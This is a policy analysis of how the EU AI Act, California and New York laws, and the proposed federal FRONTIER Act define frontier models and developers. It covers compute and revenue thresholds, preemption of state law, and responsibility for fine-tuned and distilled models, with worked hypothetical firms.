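Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many models the fixed compute thresholds would cover. Epoch first estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year from hardware spending, computing power per dollar and run length. It then simulated models using the historical distribution of training compute and counted those above each threshold.

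On current trends, Epoch expected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It expected about 10 and 61 if investment stalled, and about 80 and 528 if investment boomed. In the median case, the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a record-breaking run is about a twentieth the size of the largest run two years later and about a hundredth the size of the largest run after three years.

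The projection covers only notable models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive, historically significant or the best of their time, so it leaves some models out. It also counts a base model and its later versions as one model, whereas a regulator might count them separately. Fewer firms will have duties than there are models, because one laboratory can train several, and the US laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers that also meet a financial threshold.

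The EU's lower threshold covers more models sooner. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 paper published by the research centre GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Its main dataset also comes from Epoch, so the two forecasts are not independent.

Epoch AI's list of actual models above 10^25 dates from mid-2025 and has 33 entries. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure that Epoch labels speculative. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from September to early December 2026 don't include a new count, but they do report growth rates. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The median projection still looks plausible, since it assumed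 roughly threefold growth in investment in the largest run. However, company-wide spending also pays for answering users' queries.

The Center for Data Innovation objects that a compute threshold meant for a handful of systems is on course to cover a couple of hundred. It warns that developers of models with no catastrophic potential will pay for risk frameworks and audits. This objection depends on the newly covered models being fairly harmless, which a rising count doesn't show by itself. If a model can help someone make a weapon, the existence of two hundred similar models is no reason to stop regulating it.

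### Objections to compute, and the replies

Laboratories keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a threshold fixed at 10^26 operations will miss models as capable as those it covered in 2025. Epoch had to allow for these efficiency gains when it inferred compute from test scores. It excluded older, less efficient models from the comparison, and it declined to infer a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because the estimate would have been too high.

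One reply is that the leading laboratories use the same improvements and still train with the most compute, so the threshold continues to cover the most advanced models. This reply works well if the law is meant for dangers that only the newest models pose, but poorly for a known danger, such as assistance with a biological weapon, that models trained with less compute will pose a few years later.

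The Center for Data Innovation also objects that the threshold covers too many models, but better efficiency weakens that complaint. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 should be considerably more capable than Grok-3 was in 2025, so many of the two hundred models could be more dangerous than the first one the threshold covered. Raising the threshold to keep the group small would exempt them. That might be acceptable if defences had also improved, but a legislator would need evidence that they had.

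A second problem is that these definitions don't count compute spent on answering queries. A model often does better if it reasons at length, or if a user runs it many times and keeps the best answer. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^15 operations to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Ten billion such answers take 1.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the 6.3 × 10^24 used to train the model.

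Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the thresholds in the EU Act and the revoked US order with the UK's non-statutory plans and found that none of them counts the compute a model uses to answer. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or samples many answers, though these numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. California's total does include reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but this training can be a small part of what makes the model more capable in use.

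Extra reasoning is also hard to attribute to the developer, because a customer can pay for it after release. If Alder tests its model with a small budget per question, it may underestimate what a customer with a large budget can get from it. Ansari still regards training thresholds as a useful first screen, and others whose work Ansari reviews would add capability tests and monitoring after release. If the first screen selects models that turn out to be harmless, the capability tests will exclude them, but a dangerous model that the screen misses will not reach those tests.

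Outsiders often don't know how much compute was used to train a model, because many developers don't publish the figure. Epoch AI found 22 further models that it could not confidently place above or below 10^25 operations. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it inferred from remarks about cost that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, a range that covers almost the entire gap between the EU and US thresholds. People can be confused even about well-documented models. In September 2025, an Asia Business Daily article on South Korea's draft decree reported that no model in the world had reached 10^26 operations, but Epoch estimated that Grok-3, released seven months earlier, had used more than 4 × 10^26.

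This affects enforcement more than the duty itself, which depends on the true figure, and Alder knows that figure. A journalist or a rival can seldom show that a laboratory is wrong to consider itself below the compute threshold, so the authority needs the power to demand records.

### Defining the frontier by capability

The word "frontier" entered policy with a definition based on danger. A 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and co-authors, which Rijo quotes, applied it to highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Legislators replaced this criterion with the number of operations used to train a model, because that could be counted.

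The Center for Data Innovation proposes a return to capability-based definitions. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models by agreement with their developers, to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, consult the private sector, and update the definition regularly. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the think tank's affiliate ITIF, had made a similar complaint about South Korea, calling obligations such as compute thresholds blunt and asking for oversight based on performance.

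Such a definition could cover a small model that gives expert help with a pathogen and leave out a huge one that doesn't. It would also be much harder to apply. Alder can test the model properly only after training, so any duty to protect the model from theft during training would have to depend on something else.

Somebody would also have to test every model, including those from universities and small firms, to find out which ones the law covers. The results would depend on how hard the testers tried, and a developer hoping to avoid duties has little reason to try hard. Most of these problems become manageable if the law requires tests only from developers whose models exceed a compute threshold, then uses the results to determine which of them owe the remaining duties. The EU already comes close to this. It defines systemic risk by capability and presumes that models trained above a compute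 threshold have that capability.

A definition can also compare a model with others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. For research purposes, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. Both definitions keep the group small as the technology advances, but neither sets a fixed level of danger, because a model's status depends on how it ranks against others. Under the Forum's definition, a model that is as dangerous as ever can lose its frontier status once a single better one has been in wide use for a year.

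A South Korean bill that the lawmaker Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues introduced on 3 August 2026 would let the state designate models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Designating models directly, without a general definition, would be the quickest way to cover a dangerous small model, but a developer could not tell from the statute whether its next model would be on the list.

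### Who may move the line

Every fixed number will eventually be wrong, so it matters who can correct it.

| Rule | Who can change the number | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by delegated act | Up or down |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, informed by an annual review | Up or down |
| South Korea's decree | The government, by amending the decree | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act bill | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only |

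A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts itself, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to use one. California's review is weaker because the state's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, and the compute threshold stays at 10^26 operations unless legislators vote to change it.

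The federal bill would require a review of the compute threshold at least every two years, and a new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are usually a reason to lower the threshold, because dangerous models can then be trained with less compute, but the U.S. House of Representatives text allows the Under Secretary only to raise it.

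One argument for the restriction is that it prevents an agency from extending the law to universities and start-ups without a vote in Congress. Epoch's projection also suggests that most of the pressure will be to raise the threshold. But a threshold that is too high leaves the developer of a dangerous model with no duty under the law to assess it, which is much worse than making some firms write safety plans they didn't need.

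Suppose that in 2029 a small laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and outside testers find that it gives serious help in making a biological weapon. The EU's presumption would already apply. Under the federal bill, the laboratory would not be a frontier developer, and the Under Secretary could not change the definition to cover it, only ask Congress to do so. The same would be true of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations if an earlier Under Secretary had raised the threshold to 10^27. An official who tried to reverse that increase would probably be sued on the ground that the bill does not authorise decreases.

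Congress could partly avoid the problem by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained on the most worrying kinds of data. The 2023 executive order set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The protein model ESM3, trained with just over 10^24 operations, would have exceeded that threshold but is far below the bill's threshold of 10^26.

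## Large developers: definitions by revenue and spending

A compute threshold identifies models, but the duties, such as writing a safety plan and paying an auditor, fall on developers. As computing gets cheaper, smaller firms will be able to train models with more than 10^26 operations. Legislators have therefore added revenue or spending tests, which reserve the heaviest duties for firms that can presumably afford them. Most of the US texts call a firm that meets both the compute test and the financial test a "large frontier developer".

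Because a firm has to meet both the computing threshold and the money test, the money test can only reduce the number of firms that qualify. A company that spent $20 billion on models that each used slightly less than 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer under California's law or the federal FRONTIER Act bill. The EU AI Act has no money test for its systemic-risk duties, so they apply to small providers as well as large ones.

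### What the money tests measure

Legislators have tried four measures. The first is the cost of one training run. Training a model with about 10^26 operations could take 100,000 chips 29 days, or about 69.6 million chip-hours. The computing would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour and about $97 million at $1.40. A law with a $100 million threshold would cover a model trained at the higher price but not one trained at the lower price, even if the two models were identical.

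The second measure is total spending on training, which includes a developer's other runs. The third is revenue, which accountants already record but which may have little to do with AI. The fourth is development spending, which can include researchers' pay and failed experiments, and can therefore be much larger than the cost of the final run. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

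| Text | Status | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Over $100 million in computing costs to train the model |
| New York RAISE Act, original text | Signed December 2025 | Over $100 million in computing costs for a frontier model, and over $100 million in total on training such models |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
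| New York RAISE Act, amended | Amended March 2026 | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, 4 June 2026 | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Appears to follow the $500 million revenue test |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced 23 July 2026 | Revenue and development spending over 36 months, in two tiers |

### From SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

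SB 1047 gave the same duties to every developer of a model that passed its compute and cost tests. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on large developers but divides the duties by revenue. Frontier developers below the revenue line still have to publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents.

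New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a test that defined large developers by their computing costs. The test's second $100 million threshold could affect only developers of cheaper distilled models, because a single ordinary frontier model already cost more than that. The legislature later removed distilled models from the law. The March 2026 amendments replaced the cost test with California's revenue test. As a result, a laboratory that had spent billions but sold nothing no longer counted as a "large developer", as it had under the text signed in December.

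Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, brought the revenue test to Congress in a discussion draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office puts the threshold at $500 million in revenue. The draft required every developer above that threshold to hire a licensed organisation to check its safety work. Seven weeks later, the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

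The bill lowered the draft's revenue threshold for large developers, added a spending condition and reserved checks by licensed assessors for a new top tier. A firm that spent $2 billion on AI development over three years and has annual revenue of $600 million would have needed a licensed assessor under the draft, but needs only an ordinary audit under the bill. A firm with the same spending but annual revenue of $100 million would have had none of the draft's duties for large developers, but under the bill it has to publish a safety framework and pay for an audit.

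The U.S. House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees in July, and it was still a bill in early December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. On 2 December, Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal legislation. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

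### The three tiers in the federal bill

Under the bill, each firm's revenue and AI development spending, including those of its affiliates, are totaled over the previous 36 months and recalculated on the first day of every month. Firms in each higher tier also have the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Money test over 36 months | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
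| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue **and** at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit; send the government summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; register and pay a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue **and** at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment, with reports at least every six months; answer its recommendations and publish a redacted version of each report |

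A firm meets the lower revenue threshold if it averages about $17 million a year over the three years, far below California's $500 million. The spending condition is therefore the most likely to keep a firm with customers out of the "large" tier.

Each year, an auditor checks whether a large developer followed its own framework, which must meet minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The licensed organisation that assesses a very large developer also judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they make the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

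The Secretary could suspend a frontier developer's work on a model at any tier, including training and internal use, after finding that the model presents such a risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary makes a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

### Four firms under four texts

Suppose four organisations have each trained one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of about $167 million.

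- Dale is a laboratory with no revenue. It has spent $3 billion on AI development in the past 36 months.
- Elm is a mid-sized laboratory. It earned $600 million over those months, half of it in the last calendar year, and spent $4 billion.
- Fen is a technology giant that earns $200 billion a year and spent $50 billion.
- Grove is a private university that takes in $6 billion a year from tuition, grants and its hospital. It spent $200 million on AI.

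| Firm | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, original text | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dale | Covered | Large developer | Frontier developer only | Frontier developer only |
| Elm | Covered | Large developer | Frontier developer only | Large |
| Fen | Covered | Large developer | Large | Very large |
| Grove | Covered | Exempt for academic research | Apparently large | Frontier developer only |

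Grove's result under SB 53 is odd but seems to follow from the wording, since the test counts gross revenue from any source. A hospital's income can therefore help make a university a large frontier developer, while Dale, which only builds AI, stays below the revenue threshold.

Dale also stays in the lowest tier of the federal bill. A large developer must meet thresholds for both spending and revenue, and Dale has spent three times the required amount but earned nothing. It therefore doesn't have to adopt a framework, undergo an audit, register or report regularly on the risks from internal use. If it deployed its model, it would have to publish a report on the deployment, but the risk assessments in that report are those made under the developer's framework, which Dale doesn't need to have.

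Dale would still have to report a loss of control over its model or a theft of the weights, and the Secretary could order it to stop. But the Secretary would first have to learn of the danger without the filings that large developers send, from sources such as Dale's incident reports or a member of the public using the bill's reporting channel.

A firm like Dale is plausible. When the laboratory Safe Superintelligence launched in 2024, its founders said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. A company with that plan could do its most dangerous work before it had any customers.

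Suppose Dale starts selling in January 2029 and earns $10 million a month, with its spending still above $1 billion. On 1 June its revenue is exactly $50 million, but the definition requires revenue "in excess of" that amount. It becomes a large developer on 1 July and has 90 days to publish a framework. If the law is already more than a year old, the framework is due on 29 September, almost nine months after the first sale.

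Replacing "both" with "either" would make Dale a large developer, but it would be a poor fix because Grove's revenue would make the university a *very* large one. Using the spending test alone would work better, since it would put Dale and Elm in the middle tier, Fen at the top and Grove at the bottom. Protecting start-ups that have investors but no customers is a weak reason to keep the revenue condition for a firm that has already spent a billion dollars, because an audit would add little to its costs.

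### Regulating the firm instead of the model

The revenue and spending tests are a step towards the "entity-based regulation" that Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argued that the law should select developers by features of the business, such as research spending, rather than mainly by features of a model.

Many safety measures apply to the whole firm. Alder's security team protects all of its models, and the same managers decide what happens after a worrying test. If Alder updates a model every few weeks, a law that treats each version separately may produce many nearly identical documents without revealing a weakness in how the company makes decisions. A duty on the firm can also cover an experimental model that has no name yet. The FRONTIER Act bill partly takes this approach by requiring a large developer's framework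 to apply to all of its frontier models.

Developers would also find it harder to keep total spending below a threshold than to limit the compute of one training run. Alder can stop a run just short of 10^26 operations, but it would have to cut salaries and experiments to stay below $1 billion. And a spending test does not cover most start-ups and universities. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, gave a similar reason for the tiers, saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

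A small firm can also build a dangerous model, and the harm from a weapon made with that model's help doesn't depend on the firm's revenue. The firm might specialise in biology, benefit from cheaper training methods, or copy most of its approach from published research. Defenders of a firm-based law can reply that the biggest spenders will usually reach a dangerous capability first, so supervising them gives the government some warning. That is plausible, but the warning helps only if somebody has the power to act when cheaper models catch up, and the bill would let the Under Secretary raise the money thresholds but not lower them.

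Combining the two kinds of test would be better than choosing one. A spending test could decide which firms need a standing safety programme, and a test of dangerous capabilities could add any firm whose model met it. The FRONTIER Act bill instead applies its financial test only to firms that meet its compute test. A firm that spends heavily can therefore escape the duties by not meeting the compute test, and a firm with a dangerous model can escape the heavier duties by not meeting the financial one.

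Firms can also restructure to stay below a revenue threshold. Fen might put its laboratory in a separate company that has no revenue and gives its models to the rest of the group for free. Laws address this by counting affiliates, meaning companies under common control. But the federal bill, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or is controlled or under common control in that way. Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its laboratory directly. The drafters presumably meant to include direct ownership, and a court might read the text that way, but adding "directly or" would be safer.

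If a cloud company supplied most of Dale's money and computing power but did not control Dale, the cloud company's revenue would not count. That may be right, since an investor without control cannot run Dale's safety programme. However, the bill does not define "control", so contracts that give an investor a veto or exclusive access to the model could lead to disputes over whether the investor controls Dale.

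Firms also have some discretion in how they account for development spending. It covers AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", but the list doesn't mention answering customers' queries. A firm that uses the same chips for training and for customers has to divide the cost, and one close to $10 billion would have a reason to assign more of it to customers. Because security and evaluation count as development spending, a firm just below a threshold could cross it by spending more on safety.

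### Which state duties the bill would displace

Under the US Constitution, Congress can override state law, a power called preemption. The proposed FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill targets.

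The bill would therefore override California's duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents, New York's similar duties, and Illinois's yearly audits. States could keep general laws that do not single out AI developers, rules for those who use or deploy AI, protections for children, and conditions on what state governments buy. California's protection for whistleblowers at AI laboratories would probably survive, because it concerns retaliation against staff rather than any of the three areas. State attorneys general could also request reports under the federal law and sue developers that break it.

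The sponsors' summary suggests that the bill also covers duties already in force, and so does the ban on *enforcing* such laws as well as adopting them. But a state could argue that an existing duty is not "new", so the bill doesn't affect it.

Some firms would lose duties under the bill. An example would be a profitable software company that earns $2 billion a year, has spent $800 million on AI in three years and has trained one frontier model. California requires such a company to publish and follow a safety framework. The bill would displace that duty and put the company in the lowest federal tier, where nobody has to write a framework. Elm would gain duties, because it is below California's revenue line but would be a large developer under the bill.

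The bill could also leave large developers temporarily under neither the state duty nor the federal one. It sets no delay for overriding state law, so that part would normally apply as soon as the president signed it, but large developers would have a year or more to publish their first federal framework.

The preemption clause also has its own definition of a developer, with no compute or money test. It covers any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, except one that only deploys it. Suppose California wanted the maker of a protein model trained with 10^24 operations to report dangerous incidents. The bill would probably forbid this, because the incident-reporting clause refers to "an AI model" of any size, even though the company would owe no federal report. The state would have a better argument for requiring disclosure and audits, because those clauses depend on the term "catastrophic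 risk". The bill defines that term only for frontier models, so the state could argue that the clauses don't cover smaller ones.

The June draft's clause on state laws would have displaced more of them, since it covered any that specifically targeted the development of AI models, but it would have expired after three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but considered it harmful on balance as written because of this clause. Keith reported that Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative who wants a safety law there, complained at a December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That complaint applies more strongly to the July bill, which covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date.

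Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the same panel that differing state definitions of AI products could create uncertainty for developers. Trahan has since moved towards the states' side. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a summary Trahan published on 19 November calls for "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the bill. Democrats will control the House from January.

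It may be hard to decide which law is more protective when they cover different firms. Of the two firms here, SB 53 covers only the profitable software company, and the bill covers only Elm. If a court compared the laws as a whole, one of these firms might lose its framework duty. If it compared them firm by firm, both would keep that duty, but developers would still have to follow two sets of definitions.

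## Modified and distilled models: when someone else becomes the responsible developer

Suppose Alder publishes the weights of a language model that it trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and Brook downloads the model and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. Brook has used about 1/11,000 as much compute as Alder. But if the model has a trillion parameters, that is enough to train it on roughly 1.7 billion tokens, and people have used far less text to undo much of a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

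If Brook's version then helps someone make a weapon, a law could hold Alder responsible for creating the ability and choosing to publish it, or Brook for removing the safeguard. It could also leave nobody responsible, which can easily happen when drafters assume that one firm builds and sells each model. Alder can test before release how easily fine-tuning removes its safeguards, but it can't recall weights that are already on other people's computers. Brook can test the finished version, but it may not employ anyone who knows how.

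### A new purpose or an unplanned change

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, another firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, makes a "substantial modification" after which the system remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment (the pre-sale check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the intended purpose covered by that assessment.

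This does not depend on compute. If Brook builds the fine-tuned model into a loan-scoring product, Brook is the provider because it developed the product, and would be even if it had not changed the model's parameters. If Alder sold a general chatbot and Cairn, the bank, rewrote the chatbot's instructions so that it scored mortgage applicants, Cairn would become the provider because it changed the chatbot's purpose.

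Alder would then stop being the provider of that system, but it would normally have to give Cairn the information and technical access needed to comply, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the chatbot into a high-risk system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, notes that this duty to help can fall on firms outside the high-risk areas, and warns that the purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to discern. Under draft Commission guidance from May 2026, a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable, without excluding high-risk uses, would count as high-risk from the start, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Alder might then owe a provider's duties before Cairn changed anything.

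### The one-third test for general-purpose models

Article 25 concerns systems. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) observes that the Act does not settle who is responsible when somebody modifies a general-purpose *model*. The European Commission (2025) addressed this gap in its July 2025 guidelines, under which a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

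In the example, a third of 1.1 × 10^26 operations is about 3.7 × 10^25. Brook would have to use about 3,700 times as much compute as it did to reach that threshold, so it has none of the duties of a model provider. Alder remains the provider of the model it released.

The Commission made the threshold relative because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute. The rule of thumb for training compute shows what this means in practice:

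6 × parameters × new tokens > ⅓ × 6 × parameters × original tokens

The parameters cancel out, so a modifier meets the test roughly when it trains on more than a third as much text as the original developer did. Alder would have trained its trillion-parameter model on about 18 trillion tokens, so Brook would need to train on more than 6 trillion. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes it as "primarily forward-looking".

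A modifier that crosses the threshold with a model without systemic risk must only document the modification and its new training data, and apply its copyright policy to that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full systemic-risk duties.

If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is instead fixed at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Oddly, the same modification can then carry different duties depending on what the original developer discloses. Suppose Brook spends 10^25 operations modifying Alder's model. If Alder has published its training compute, Brook is well below the threshold. If Alder has kept the figure secret and Brook can't estimate it, Brook is above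 the threshold and owes systemic-risk duties.

A Commission spokesperson defended the high threshold by pointing to the many European businesses that adapt models made by others, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. That is a good reason to spare most of them, but compute is a poor measure of the danger a modification adds, since removing safeguards takes little compute. The Commission could in principle still treat Brook as a provider, because the compute figure is only indicative and the underlying question is whether systemic risk changed significantly. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives firms little reason to expect this, since it says modifiers become providers "specifically" when they pass one third.

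Alder may still have to consider modifications like Brook's. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones, so Alder's risk assessment should cover the cheap removal of its safeguards.

Who holds the weights also matters. If Brook fine-tunes the model through an interface on Alder's servers, the Commission may regard Alder as the firm making the change. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes later answers from the AI Office that also cover how duties shift when another firm modifies a model.

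The Commission does not appear to have revised the test. Mayer Brown gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines, but its summary matches the 2025 text. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

### SB 1047 and the original laboratory

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have left Alder responsible for Brook's version. The bill called a model above its compute and cost thresholds a "covered model". Pillsbury says "covered model derivatives" included unmodified copies of such a model and copies with post-training changes other than fine-tuning. Fine-tuned copies also counted if the fine-tuning used less than 3 × 10^25 operations, according to Foley (2024).

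Under the bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the fine-tuned model became a covered model in its own right if fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. An earlier version, summarised by a California Assembly committee, had no cost condition. Adding one would have changed little at the time, because that many operations cost about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour, well above the $10 million threshold.

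Brook used 10^22 operations, 3,000 times fewer than the threshold, so its version is a derivative. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a commentary that defends the bill, says that when somebody builds a model from Meta's Llama, Meta is responsible for the safety question. Most people who adapt open models would have had no duties under the bill.

Open-model developers fairly objected to this, since Alder would have been answerable for changes it could neither see nor stop. But Alder alone decides whether to publish the weights, and it can try the obvious modifications first. When the change is small and the original model is very capable, it seems better for Alder to bear the duty than Brook, and much better than for no one to bear it.

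For a model trained with about 10^26 operations, SB 1047's threshold and the Commission's one-third threshold are close, but the gap widens as models grow. If Alder's next model took 10^27 operations, a modifier would become responsible after using 3 × 10^25 operations under the bill, but only after using 3.3 × 10^26 in Europe.

### Whose compute counts in the state laws and the federal bill?

California's SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act bill have no separate rule for those who modify an existing model. All three add the compute of the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material or substantial modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Brook's version therefore totals 1.1001 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model.

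Brook isn't necessarily a frontier developer. SB 53, in the text from Counsel Stack, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on it to meet the law's specifications for such a model. The amended New York law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same wording.

One could argue that Brook satisfies it. Fine-tuning is training, and the specifications add the original run to whatever came later, so Brook's total would include Alder's 1.1 × 10^26. The more natural reading is that Brook itself must have used the threshold amount. A company can't "intend to use" computing power that another company used last year. The clause would also have no effect if training any frontier model were enough, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. The wider reading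 would also make a student who fine-tunes an open model over a weekend a frontier developer.

Law-firm summaries don't settle the point. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes frontier developers as those that have trained or initiated the training of a frontier model, which alone would cover Brook. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) reads both state laws as counting cumulative compute but excluding small developers. These positions are compatible if cumulative compute determines whether the model qualifies and the firm's own spending determines whether the developer does.

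The federal bill is less clear because the U.S. House of Representatives text drops the words about what the person has used. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications". The entity that trains the model would ordinarily be the one using the power, so the narrow reading is still plausible, but a regulator could more easily argue for the wide one. Under the wide reading, Brook would have the reporting duties of the lowest tier.

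| Rule | When a modifier becomes responsible | Alder's model with Brook's 10^22 operations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (law) | Unplanned change affecting compliance or purpose, or a new high-risk purpose | Depends on use; Brook, if it sells a loan-scoring product |
| Commission guidelines, general-purpose models (non-binding) | Over a third of the original compute | Alder for the original; Brook owes no model duties |
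| SB 1047 (vetoed bill) | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | Alder |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act (laws) | Probably over 10^26 operations of its own | Alder for its own release; probably nobody for the new version |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Unclear | Brook on the wide reading; as in the state laws on the narrow one |

Alder still has some responsibility under the state laws. They define catastrophic risk to include the risk that a developer's "deployment" of a model will materially contribute to a disaster, and deploying includes making the model available for modification. A large developer's assessment before releasing weights should therefore consider what people like Brook will do with them, but nobody has to publish a report on what Brook did.

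A more serious gap arises when the modification itself takes the model over the threshold. Suppose Alder trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and Brook adds 6 × 10^24. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But Alder has never trained a frontier model, and Brook's own compute is far below the threshold, so on the narrow reading neither is a frontier developer.

Selling a model can have a similar effect. Under the 2025 text of the RAISE Act, a buyer that acquired full intellectual property rights in a frontier model became the responsible developer. The amended definition omits this rule. If Alder sold all rights to its model and kept no copy, it would still be a frontier developer because it had trained the model, and the buyer apparently would not be one if it had never trained a model itself.

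### Distilled models

A distilled model, or student, does not start from Alder's parameters, so it has no "preceding foundation model" whose compute the US laws would add to its total. It counts as a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations.

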